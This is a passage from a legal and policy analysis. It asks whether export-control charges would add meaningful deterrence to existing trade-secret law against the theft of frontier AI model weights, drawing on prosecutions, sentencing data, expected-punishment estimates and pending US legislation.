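On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice announced three charges, including conspiracy to violate ECRA, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors allege he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million in servers to China. An FBI official said Lui had sold them to the Chinese government. Even if he did, economic espionage law would cover the sales only if they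 involved a stolen trade secret.

In another case, filed in Florida in November 2025, prosecutors combined ECRA, smuggling and money-laundering charges, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* (2025). These charges suit hardware smuggling because it involves shipments, customs declarations and payments. Investigators can also seize the goods, and in the wider investigation that included Hao Global, they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

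Server logs might show when the engineer uploaded the weights and where he sent them, but he would have no customs form to falsify, and officers would have no shipment to stop. He ordinarily would not need a license to send the weights to the unlisted startup in Shenzhen, though he would need one to ship it an H100 server.

The chip cases show how a clear entry on the export control list can help prosecutors. Even with a similar entry for model weights, prosecutors would still have to find the transfer.

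### How common these cases are and what sentences they bring

Prosecutions for stealing trade secrets are uncommon. In a 2021 study for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, law professor Andrew Chongseh Kim examined 190 Economic Espionage Act cases, with 276 defendants, from 1996 through 2020. That is about eight cases a year, counting both economic espionage and ordinary trade-secret theft.

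Counts of export prosecutions are harder to compare because several agencies enforce different laws, and one case can include export, smuggling and sanctions charges. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force announced about two dozen criminal cases in its first 19 months, through September 2024. Many involved exports or sanctions, but the total also includes Ding's theft case and leaves out export prosecutions brought outside the strike force.

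The number of prosecutions is small compared with the FBI's caseload. Former FBI director Christopher Wray testified that the bureau had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese espionage operations, according to The Cipher Brief. These investigations cover much more than technology theft, so the figure is not a measure of what share of thefts leads to charges.

Prison terms in the better-known export cases are often around four years. Wenxia Man received 50 months for conspiring to export fighter-jet engines, a drone and related technical data to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Woman Sentenced to 50 Months in Prison*. ICE, the immigration and customs agency, reported that Si Chen received 46 months for her part in a scheme to export space communications technology.

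Peter Ajak and Abraham Keech conspired to send weapons to South Sudan and pleaded guilty under both ECRA and the arms export law. They received 46 and 41 months, respectively, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Defendants Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Illegally Export Weapons*. The eight defendants in this group, including Ajak, Keech, Su, Roth, Sotis and Shih, received sentences of 41 to 85 months, with a median of 47.

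Sentences in the theft cases vary more. Ding received just under 12 months, Zheng 24, Gong 46, Jin 48 and Xu 240. The median is 46 months, almost the same as in the export cases. These 13 people are not a representative sample, because the government tends to publicize serious cases and several of the export defendants dealt in military items. Some of the 13 were also convicted of other offenses. The sample is too small to show which law usually brings longer sentences, but there is no sign in these cases that an export conviction reliably leads to a much longer one.

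No American prosecutor appears to have publicly charged anyone with exporting model weights, which is unsurprising because Commerce never enforced 4E091. A sealed case could exist, since indictments can stay sealed while investigators look for a suspect.

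## How much deterrence an export charge would add

Marginal deterrence is the deterrence a new charge adds to the charges prosecutors already have. An engineer who steals model weights already faces up to 10 or 15 years in prison under theft law. The 20-year maximum for an unlicensed export therefore deters him further only if it changes the punishment he realistically expects.

The simplest way to estimate that punishment is to multiply three numbers:

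expected punishment = chance of arrest × chance of conviction after arrest × sentence

Suppose investigators arrest a quarter of the people who steal model weights, courts convict 80 percent of those arrested, and the average sentence is 48 months. The expected sentence for a thief is then 0.25 × 0.8 × 48 = 9.6 months. If an export charge raised this to 12 months, it would add 2.4 months. This calculation assumes that thieves weigh the odds. It also leaves out consequences such as a ruined career, but a theft conviction brings most of those even without an export charge.

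Nobody knows the chance of arrest for stealing weights, so 25 percent is an assumption. The conviction rate has some support from *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021), which covers people charged with either theft offense from 1996 through 2020. Among defendants whose cases had ended, 70 percent were convicted of trade-secret theft and another 11 percent of fraud or other serious crimes. The 48-month sentence is close to the median in the publicized theft cases described earlier, but is probably too high for trade-secret thieves in general.

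### Illustration 1: a higher maximum sentence

Suppose the export charge only raises the maximum sentence, from 15 years for one count of economic espionage to 20 years. If judges always imposed the maximum, expected punishment would rise by a third, from 36 months to 48.

Judges rarely impose the maximum sentence, and raising it adds no deterrence for a thief who would receive 48 months either way. If five percent of convicted thieves would now get 20 years instead of 15, the average sentence would rise from 48 months to 51. With a 20 percent chance of conviction, expected punishment would rise by only 0.6 months.

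Prosecutors can also obtain a sentence longer than 15 years without export law by charging several theft counts. *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition* (Lifhits, 2024) reports that Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer, received his 20-year sentence for two conspiracies and two attempts under the theft statutes. His sentence equals the maximum for one export count.

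### Illustration 2: an easier conviction

Suppose the sentence stays at 48 months, but the export charge lets prosecutors convict without proving that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. If they could charge only economic espionage and won half their cases, expected punishment would be 6 months. If an export charge raised their success rate to 85 percent, expected punishment would rise to 10.2 months, an increase of 70 percent.

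This comparison overstates the export charge's advantage, because prosecutors can already avoid the foreign-government element by charging ordinary trade-secret theft. In Kim's data, 46 percent of the 276 defendants had allegedly stolen for someone in China, but prosecutors charged only 31 defendants, or 11 percent, with economic espionage. When a judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions, he still had seven convictions for trade-secret theft.

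If the ordinary theft charge already leads to a conviction 80 percent of the time, the export charge raises the conviction rate by only five points, and the gain falls from 4.2 months to 0.6.

| Assumption | Chance of arrest | Chance of conviction after arrest | Average sentence | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft charges only | 25% | 80% | 48 months | 9.6 months |
| The export charge gives 5% of convicted thieves five more years | 25% | 80% | 51 months | 10.2 months |
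| The export charge makes conviction more likely | 25% | 85% | 48 months | 10.2 months |
| Theft charges only, with better detection | 30% | 80% | 48 months | 11.5 months |

The two versions of the export charge tie because of the numbers chosen. With these figures, one more conviction per 100 arrests deters as much as five extra years for one in every 100 convicted thieves. Easier conviction would matter more if it helped in more than a handful of cases, but that seems unlikely because the chance of conviction can't rise much from 80 percent. The higher maximum would matter more if many convicted thieves would otherwise receive exactly 15 years, which also seems unlikely because few sentences come near the maximum.

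A five-point improvement in the chance of arrest adds 1.9 months, about three times as much as either version of the export charge.

### When the loss is hard to prove

An export charge could have a larger effect by raising the sentencing range when the theft guideline produces a very short one. Stealing weights leads to a long range only if the court accepts a large financial loss, and Lifhits shows that courts often refuse to. The victim usually still has its secret, so prosecutors rely on the loss the thief intended. Since 2015, the guidelines have defined intended loss as harm the thief "purposely sought to inflict", and some courts do not accept development costs as evidence of it.

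Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, took company documents while setting up a competing business in China. The government estimated the loss at more than $550 million, but the trial judge set it at zero because prosecutors had not shown that Xue wanted the company to lose that amount. The judge sentenced her to eight months in prison, and the Third Circuit upheld the loss finding. Yihao Pu, who stole trading algorithms from financial firms, was first sentenced to 36 months based on $12 million in development costs. The Seventh Circuit rejected that figure, and he was resentenced to 18 months.

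An engineer who sells weights could make the same argument. He wanted the buyer's money and may not have expected the developer to lose anything close to the cost of the training run. If the judge agrees and the theft did not benefit a foreign government, his guideline range for theft could be as low as zero to six months.

The export guideline does not depend on loss. Its range starts at 63 months at the higher offense level and 15 months at the lower one. With the same 20 percent overall chance of conviction, replacing a six-month theft sentence with 63 months would add 11.4 months of expected punishment, while 15 months would add 1.8. The 63-month sentence would bring his expected punishment to 12.6 months, compared with 9.6 in the original example.

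Actual export sentences are a reason to expect less deterrence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *National Defense Offenses* reports an average sentence of 23 months in fiscal year 2025 for a category that combines export-control offenses with financial transactions linked to terrorism. Replacing a six-month sentence with a 23-month one would add 3.4 months to expected punishment.

Export sentences also do not look much longer than theft sentences overall. Kim found averages of 12 months for convicted defendants with Western names and 27 months for those of Chinese descent. He warned that racial bias might explain some of the gap, although he could not control for the seriousness of the crimes. Lifhits cites a judge who said at a 2018 sentencing that "the vast, vast majority" of people sentenced under the theft statute received between zero and 24 months.

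An export charge would add the most deterrence against a thief who sends very valuable weights to a restricted recipient but causes no loss that prosecutors can prove. It would add much less if the court accepted the developer's costs as the loss, because the sentencing range for theft would then be higher than the range for the export offense.

### Why detection probably matters more than the charge

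In the model, a 20 percent chance of four years in prison counts the same as a 10 percent chance of eight. In their formal version, Durlauf and Nagin hold the product of probability and sentence length constant to ask whether certainty or severity has more influence on decisions about crime. People may not respond equally to both. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the Justice Department's research agency, concluded that the certainty of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

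The criminologist Daniel Nagin refined this conclusion in *Deterrence*, attributing the effect to the certainty of arrest rather than to what happens afterward. This counts against any new charge, because a higher conviction rate and a longer sentence both come after the arrest. On this view, an export charge deters theft mainly if it makes thieves easier to catch, for example by giving companies new reasons to notice and report suspicious transfers.

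Much of this research concerns ordinary crime, and an engineer who plans a theft for months may think harder about the law than a burglar does. He also has a well-paid career to lose. These differences might make him more sensitive to a possible prison term, but they also mean he would have a lot to lose from a theft charge alone.

### The engineer

For the engineer in the original hypothetical, the export charge currently adds no deterrence, because he needs no license to upload the weights to a startup that isn't on the Entity List. The charge could add deterrence if the recipient were Huawei, which is on the list.

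Jonathan Soong's case is a closer precedent for that version than the chip-smuggling cases. Soong worked for a NASA contractor and secretly sold aviation software to Beihang University in Beijing, which was on the Entity List. He pleaded guilty to willfully violating the EAR and was sentenced to 20 months in prison (WorldECR, 2025). The case shows that prosecutors can use export law against an insider who sends software to a restricted recipient, but 20 months is well within the range of sentences for trade-secret theft.

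A thief who knows the rules could also avoid the export charge by choosing a different buyer. If he would have stolen the weights anyway, the Entity List might lead him to sell them to an unlisted startup instead of Huawei. The list still has some value, because it makes delivery to the most worrying companies riskier, but it does not protect the developer, and the startup might pass the weights on.

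The charge also cannot deter an engineer who has never heard of export law. Training would give him a reason to fear the rules and would help prosecutors prove willfulness. It could therefore improve deterrence more cheaply than a longer sentence would, but it needs a clear rule on which transfers are illegal. At present, trainers would have to explain that sending the same file to two companies in Shenzhen can have different consequences under export law.

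### The hacker abroad

A hacker who stays in China has little to fear from either charge. If his chance of arrest is one percent and the other numbers stay the same, his expected punishment is about 0.4 months. Even if the export charge added five years to every sentence, his expected punishment would rise by only about half a month.

Defendants in trade-secret cases are also often outside American reach. Kim found 17 whom prosecutors had charged publicly while they were out of reach. Prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed so that a suspect does not know it is dangerous to travel. Kim wondered whether the prosecutors ever expected to have to prove these cases in court.

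A hacker who works for a state has more protection. His employer may give him orders, a salary and a promise never to hand him over. If he fears anything, it is probably arrest abroad. American authorities caught Yanjun Xu that way when he traveled to Belgium, and the theft charges were enough to extradite him and imprison him for up to 20 years. Adding an export charge would not have made the trip noticeably riskier.

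Other governments and companies may still learn what happened from public charges against a hacker abroad, and the charges can keep him from traveling for the rest of his career. A hacking or theft indictment does both just as well. An export charge would be more useful against a hacker who steals for a company, because the company may have something to lose even when he does not.

### The foreign buyer

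A company that buys stolen weights may have assets in the United States, executives who travel and a business that depends on American chips. But if its own conduct has no connection to the United States, the expected punishment under theft law could be close to zero. Almost all the deterrence would then come from export law, provided the company knows that an earlier transfer broke the EAR.

Prison would probably account for little of the deterrence, because executives can stay in countries that will not extradite them. Fines could also be modest. Suppose a company in Dubai pays $5 million for weights that save it $100 million in training costs. If BIS treated the purchase price as the value of the transaction and charged one violation, the maximum civil fine would be twice that price, or $10 million, and the company would still be $85 million ahead.

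An order cutting the company off from American goods is a much stronger threat. A data-center operator that needs new Nvidia chips every few years could lose its business. BIS can impose such an order, or add the company to the Entity List, without a criminal conviction. The criminal charge therefore adds less deterrence to export law than it first appears to, although a criminal investigation may produce the evidence for these measures.

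The threat also depends on how much the buyer still has to lose. Huawei is already on the Entity List and awaiting sentence, so another case would hurt it less than it would hurt a cloud company with no record.

The Treasury Department could also put pressure on buyers through sanctions. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and possible sanctions. The announcement followed speculation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used American companies' intellectual property to train its Kimi K3 model. If sanctions become a realistic response to stolen weights, an export charge will add less deterrence for foreign buyers.

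### The developer

A developer that sends its own weights abroad commits no theft, so export law may be the only criminal deterrent. If so, all of the expected punishment from an export charge adds to deterrence.

Companies can respond strongly to export law when they know it applies to them. Anthropic, for example, shut down two models worldwide after Commerce's June 2026 letter, which a thief would probably have ignored. A large developer has lawyers, investors and government contracts, and its managers usually have no personal reason to risk prison for a transfer that would benefit the company.

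That episode does not show that Anthropic complied because of criminal penalties. The company also depended on American officials for later approvals and would have faced heavy public criticism for ignoring the order. Civil penalties and the loss of export privileges might have been enough to make it comply.

David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, has said that companies too often treat the agency's penalties "as a mere cost of doing business" (quoted by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, 2026). The fixed maximum civil fine is now about $374,000 per violation, compared with $1.2 million under the arms export law. The alternative maximum, twice the transaction's value, might matter more for the most valuable weights, but it is difficult to apply when a developer moves a file between its own data centers and nobody pays for it. BIS has also asked for a ten-year limitation period instead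 of five.

The Justice Department also rewards companies that report their own violations. After Soong's employer disclosed what he had done, cooperated and improved its controls, the department declined to prosecute the company. According to WorldECR, the department's policy creates a presumption against prosecution in such cases. The policy lowers the expected punishment for a company that reports but makes it more likely that the employee responsible will be caught.

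The threat of an export charge currently has little practical effect on developers, because most destinations do not require a license. Commercial interest already discourages a developer from giving its best model to Huawei, but a developer might want to save money by storing weights in a foreign data center with weak security. The government may think the risk of theft is too high, but export law does not prevent the transfer if the operator is unlisted and the developer knows of no restricted use. Adding weights to the list of controlled items would probably change more decisions by developers than by thieves.

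### The best arguments for an export charge

Supporters of an export charge can argue that it would be easier to prove than theft. Prosecutors would not have to show that the developer had protected the weights properly or that the thief wanted to help a foreign government. This argument is strongest when the recipient is a private company on the Entity List, because the listing is public and the thief's loyalty to China does not matter.

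However, the charge can be hard to prove. A jury convicted Yi-Chi Shih on every count, but the trial judge initially acquitted him on two export counts because the government had not shown that the chips needed a license, according to the opinion posted by FindLaw. The judge later reinstated one verdict, and an appeals court restored the other. The control list had an entry for those chips but has none for weights. Even if prosecutors proved that exporting the weights required a license, they would also need to prove that the engineer knew his export was illegal.

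The export charge is also no easier to prove than economic espionage when the foreign government's role matters most. If an engineer sends unlisted weights to Chinese military intelligence through an unlisted front company, prosecutors must prove that the engineer knew who would receive them in order to show that a license was required. Evidence of that knowledge would usually also prove the intent needed for economic espionage.

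An export charge might also let a developer reveal less in court. In a theft trial, the defense can question the developer's security staff about every failure that let someone take the file. An export trial over a transfer to Huawei could focus on the file's contents, its destination and the lack of a license. If this made developers more willing to report thefts, it might increase the chance of arrest, which matters more for deterrence than the severity of the sentence.

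An export charge would spare the developer from proving that the weights were secret and reasonably protected only if prosecutors left out the theft charge. Leaving it out would be risky if the license requirement or the engineer's knowledge was uncertain. If a future list entry used training operations as its test, an export trial could also expose training records that a theft trial would not need.

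Export law and theft law both let prosecutors act before the weights leave the country. An engineer who copies the file without permission has usually completed a theft before he tries to export anything. Early intervention is a better reason to use export law when a developer plans to transfer its own weights, because there is no theft to charge.

H.R. 8283, a House bill, proposes a finding that the government should "identify, punish, and deter" attacks that extract closed models, including their weights. An export listing could help by making it clear to engineers that sending weights abroad is a national-security offense as well as a wrong against their employer. It could also make colleagues more likely to report suspicious behavior.

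An export charge can deter only people who know about it. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs says tougher penalties often fail to deter partly because offenders know little about the punishment for specific crimes. Frontier developers could reduce this ignorance by training their staff and putting warnings on files. Chenguang Gong copied files marked "EXPORT CONTROLLED" anyway. His case does not prove that such warnings are useless, because engineers who heed them are not prosecuted. But the current message is confusing: BIS listed closed weights, told exporters that it would not enforce the listing, and then removed it.

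The most promising argument for an export charge concerns intermediaries, who might help investigators catch thieves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes responses to sanctions evasion that include export penalties for suppliers and middlemen who take part in diversion, and liability for computing providers that do not check their customers carefully enough. A thief with two terabytes of weights may need a foreign hosting company to store them, a broker to find a buyer and a bank to receive the money, all of which have more to lose than an anonymous hacker.

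Existing export law does not require cloud providers to inspect every large file their customers upload. A provider is usually liable only if it knows about a violation, and encryption can hide a file's contents from it. A developer could circulate a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights, but changing a single number in the file would produce a different fingerprint. Tougher duties would work better against businesses that run the model than against those that only store it, because running the model requires decrypting it. An extra criminal charge against the thief would not create those duties.

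### What the direct evidence can show

No published study appears to have measured whether adding an export charge to theft charges prevents technology theft. Counting prosecutions cannot answer the question, because a low number could mean either that the law discourages violations or that investigators rarely discover them. King's College London's *Countries that have prosecuted WMD export control violators* (2015) cautioned that the number of successful cases does not measure how well a country's export controls work, although it considered effective courts essential to them.

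The closest thing to a test of tougher penalties is the increase in fines for economic espionage. *House Report 112-610* said the bill to raise them would protect American jobs and technology by "enhancing criminal deterrence". The law that President Obama signed in January 2013 raised the maximum fine for individuals from $500,000 to $5 million, according to Inside Privacy's *Foreign and Economic Espionage Penalty Enhancement Act of 2012 signed into law*. For organizations, it changed the maximum from $10 million to the greater of $10 million or three times the value of the stolen secret.

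No study appears to have isolated the effect of this change. Two months later, PAG (2013), a group of practicing lawyers that advises the Sentencing Commission, recommended in testimony that the Commission keep monitoring sentences because more data would soon be available. Later data show no obvious drop in cases. Kim counted an average of 9.7 defendants a year charged with either theft offense from 1996 to 2009, 13.1 under the Obama administration and 16.3 during the first three years of the Trump administration.

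These figures do not show that the higher fines failed. The Justice Department gave Chinese trade-secret theft more attention during this period and created its China Initiative in 2018. More investigators could have produced more charges even if thefts were falling. There were also only 31 economic espionage defendants in 25 years, too few for a simple comparison of charges before and after 2013 to detect a modest effect. Higher fines are also a poor stand-in for an export charge, because they did not change what prosecutors had to prove or how long a defendant could spend in prison.

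AI chips offer a more recent comparison. Since 2022, the most advanced chips have been clearly identified on the export-control list and have required a license for export to China, with up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that smuggling had probably occurred on a scale that significantly undermined the controls. It also found that earlier smuggling of American technology to China had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. The listing and the high maximum sentence evidently did not stop chip smuggling, though there might have been much more of it without them. The arrests of 2025 and 2026 may have made smugglers think they are more likely to be caught, but it is too early to know whether the arrests reduced smuggling.

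The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so researchers have no record of thefts to compare before and after BIS created or repealed 4E091. Good security, fear of existing theft law and a lack of capable thieves could all explain the absence of known cases. Developers may also have failed to notice thefts, or noticed them and not disclosed them.

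## Costs of the export route and narrower alternatives

To punish an engineer who sends weights to an unlisted startup in Shenzhen, BIS would have to require a license for a very wide range of transfers. Most people who open or move a frontier model's weights do so as part of their jobs, and the requirement would apply to them too. The burden on them would depend mainly on the exceptions BIS wrote into the rule.

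### Foreign staff at American developers

The June 2026 order had no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights alone would also affect foreign employees, though not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. In the short term, it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Over time, it would make recruiting abroad much harder for American developers.

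Licensing each employee could be slow. Under the EAR, agencies have up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, so a new engineer could miss most of the work on a model. A requirement limited to China would still affect many people. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China.

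Many of those researchers are probably citizens or permanent residents by now, so the deemed-export rule does not apply to them. Cautious employers sometimes restrict such people anyway. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks discriminated against some workers, including permanent residents it had required to show a foreign passport.

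The 2025 rule avoided most of this burden through its exemption for regular employees. A new listing could copy that exemption, perhaps extending it to contractors and visiting researchers, and still cover the engineer's upload.

### Copies in overseas data centers

Developers have ordinary reasons to run models abroad. Servers near the customer respond faster, a foreign site may have spare chips, and some customers need their data to stay in their own country. Under a worldwide listing, a developer that released six models a year and ran each in ten foreign countries would make 60 controlled exports a year, not counting minor updates. One license can cover many exports, but the company would still have to check each data center's operator, keep records and wait for BIS approval before adding a site.

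This burden would be modest today because the leading developers mostly keep their weights in the United States. It could grow if the government's export policy succeeds. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* described a federal program, created in July 2025, that packages chips, tools and models into ready-made systems for allies. An ally that wants to run an American model on its own machines needs the weights. The program promises its participants faster license reviews, but a small developer outside it would have to wait for an ordinary review.

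### Foreign customers

Many foreign customers learned in June 2026 that the US government could cut off their access to an American model overnight. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed the danger of relying too much on particular models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected more such blocks. A technology industry source told Axios that global customers would "have a harder time committing to purchasing US-made AI."

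These were predictions made within days of the order, and none of them measured lost sales. The European Union had started its campaign to reduce dependence on foreign technology before the order. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some uses. But he thought no other country was close enough in data centers or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

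A listing that covered only weights would damage trust less than the June order did, because a law firm in Toronto, for example, could keep using the model through its API. The listing would most affect the customers who were most worried about depending on the United States and responded to the order by asking for a copy they could run themselves. They would need a license, and BIS could refuse it.

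### Whether a hacked developer would report the theft

A listing could also discourage developers from reporting thefts. A developer does not export its weights when a hacker takes them, so the theft itself should not lead to a penalty. But investigators reviewing the access logs might find, for example, that ten foreign contractors had opened the weights without the licenses the new listing required. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and at about $374,000 per violation, the developer could face a maximum of at least $3.7 million for a mistake that would have gone unnoticed if it had not reported the theft.

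BIS's rules on voluntary self-disclosure partly address this problem. Under section 764.5 of the EAR, BIS counts a company's report of its own violations in the company's favor. In a non-egregious case, disclosure caps the starting point for the penalty at half the value of the transaction. Deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against the company.

However, disclosure does not bring immunity, and the company may lose credit for disclosing if another agency has already learned of the violation from someone else and opened an inquiry. The transaction value is also hard to calculate when a contractor opens a file and nobody pays for it. A developer's lawyers might reasonably advise finishing an internal review before calling the FBI, which would give the thief more time.

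BIS could reduce the risk by promising not to penalize unintentional violations revealed by a developer's prompt report of a theft. A House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would require Commerce to create a channel for developers to share information about attacks quickly and confidentially. The provision does not stop Commerce from using the information against the company that supplied it. It also covers only what the bill calls "model extraction attacks", which mainly means copying a model's abilities by querying it.

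### The encryption cases

Developers who want to publish their weights might have a constitutional objection to a license requirement. In the 1990s, the government required licenses to export encryption software, and posting it online counted as an export. Two professors argued that the requirement violated the First Amendment.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, which he wanted to share with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed a license to export the code, a paper about it and his instructions in English. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it is published. The rules let officials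 refuse a license on broad national-security grounds, set no deadline for deciding applications referred to the President, and did not let applicants appeal a final decision to a court.

The ruling has little legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules a few months later, and the larger panel never decided the constitutional question.

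Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department had told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license but would need one for an electronic version containing the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court did not strike down the rules. It said that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, and it sent the case back to the trial court to consider the newly relaxed regulations.

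Weights are harder to describe as speech than source code is. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, the court in Bernstein's case distinguished his source code, which it called "text intended for human understanding", from other machine-read code. Nobody reads a file of weights that way. A developer could reply that researchers share weights so that others can study a model and check their results. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. That comparison might persuade a court to give published weights some protection, but neither case decided whether weights are protected.

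The engineer has a much weaker claim than either professor. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their own work, while he is secretly delivering somebody else's work to one buyer. Courts also allow restrictions on disclosing trade secrets. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allowed a judge to order a man to stop posting trade secrets online, if they were still secret.

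Someone who reposts weights that a thief has already published has a stronger First Amendment defense than the thief. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue, because he had no part in recording it. The Court left open whether this protection extends to disclosing trade secrets.

A thief might still argue that the licensing system is unconstitutional for everyone, which would make his own lack of a license irrelevant. The Ninth Circuit allowed such a challenge when a licensing system is closely connected to expression and gives officials power to suppress speech they dislike. A listing that exempts published weights, as 4E091 did, would probably survive because it mostly covers private transfers. The challenge would be more serious if BIS required a license to publish weights.

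### Strategic technology or discretionary licensing

Supporters of tighter control see frontier models as national assets and think their owners should not always have the final say. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, argued in a statement on the committee's page *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* that China is trying to steal AI models because it is behind, and he called for modernized export controls. A committee report recommended that Commerce treat model extraction as industrial espionage and that cases be referred to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against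 arbitrary decisions.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. They cannot do this for a model in the cloud, and a user can hide their location or pass the model's answers to someone else. The institute also warned that any administration could now use such an order against any developer it found inconvenient, without having to show actual harm.

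Criticism came from the left as well as the right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, noted that two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The center accepted that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wanted Congress to define the power and require disclosure and judicial review. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers from both parties had demanded to know the order's legal basis. The White House said it was balancing innovation with national security.

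R Street's argument about chokepoints is convincing for remote use but less so for weights. Inspectors cannot trace a copied file by a serial number either, but a license requirement still affects companies that obey the law and gives prosecutors a charge if they find the thief. The objection to discretion is strongest against confidential letters like the June order. A published list entry with a technical definition would limit officials' discretion more, since it would apply equally to every developer whose model met the definition. Naming individual models in the entry would give thieves clearer notice but restore some of that discretion, because officials would choose the names.

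### Bills in Congress

None of the bills described here would put weights back on the control list or create a separate crime of stealing them. The most important one for the engineer's case, the *Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would change economic espionage law so that any organization domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea counts as a "foreign instrumentality". Stealing weights to benefit a private startup in Shenzhen could then be economic espionage even if the startup had no government ties.

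Senator Tom Cotton said the Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act would remove the need to prove that the Chinese government controls a company (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn, Cotton, Moolenaar Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act*, 2026). Members introduced the bill in both chambers in July 2026 as S. 5024 and H.R. 9789, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

The bill would also raise sentences, because the theft guideline uses the statute's definition of a foreign instrumentality. A theft that benefits a foreign instrumentality adds four offense levels, instead of the two added for sending a secret abroad, and the total must be at least level 14. If the court accepted a loss of $167 million, the engineer's range would rise from 121–151 months to 151–188 months. If prosecutors could not prove any loss, the range would rise from 0–6 months to 15–21 months, the same as for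 an export violation at the lower offense level.

The bill is drafted very broadly, however. Stealing a secret for a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary could count as espionage, because the subsidiary is domiciled in China. Kim's concern about racial bias also applies, because the bill would make the more serious charge easier to prove mainly in cases connected to China.

Another House bill, H.R. 4081, would set a ten-year minimum sentence for economic espionage that helps one of these countries, according to congress.wiki's *United States House Bill 4081*. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced it in June 2025, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. With the 20 percent overall chance of conviction assumed earlier, a ten-year sentence would raise expected punishment from 9.6 months to 24. But the minimum would apply only if prosecutors won the espionage count. They failed to win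 that count against Hanjuan Jin and could not preserve a conviction on it against Linwei Ding.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, is mainly about distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after an April 2026 markup, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. As introduced, it would direct the government to identify foreign attackers, publish their names, consider them for the Entity List and allow sanctions that freeze their American assets. Its definition of an attack refers to "querying", so a hacker who only copied a model's weights might fall outside it.

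H.R. 8283 could still affect weight theft indirectly. If BIS put a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List for distillation, and the listing covered all items subject to the EAR, a license would be required to send the laboratory even weights that are not on the Commerce Control List. The bill's definition of an attack is also broad enough to include a foreign researcher who broke a developer's terms of service by using a model's answers to improve another model. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supported the bill but wanted changes so that it would not discourage legitimate research.

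A similar Senate proposal, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), would authorize export controls and financial sanctions against foreign organizations behind extraction attacks, according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026). It went to the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026.

Senator Josh Hawley's S. 321, the most far-reaching proposal, would ban AI imports from China and AI exports to China, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and fines of up to $100 million for companies, according to TechInformed. It would make the engineer's upload to Shenzhen illegal regardless of who received it, but it would also make it illegal for an American student to download a free Chinese model. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill would hurt American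 technical dominance. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*.

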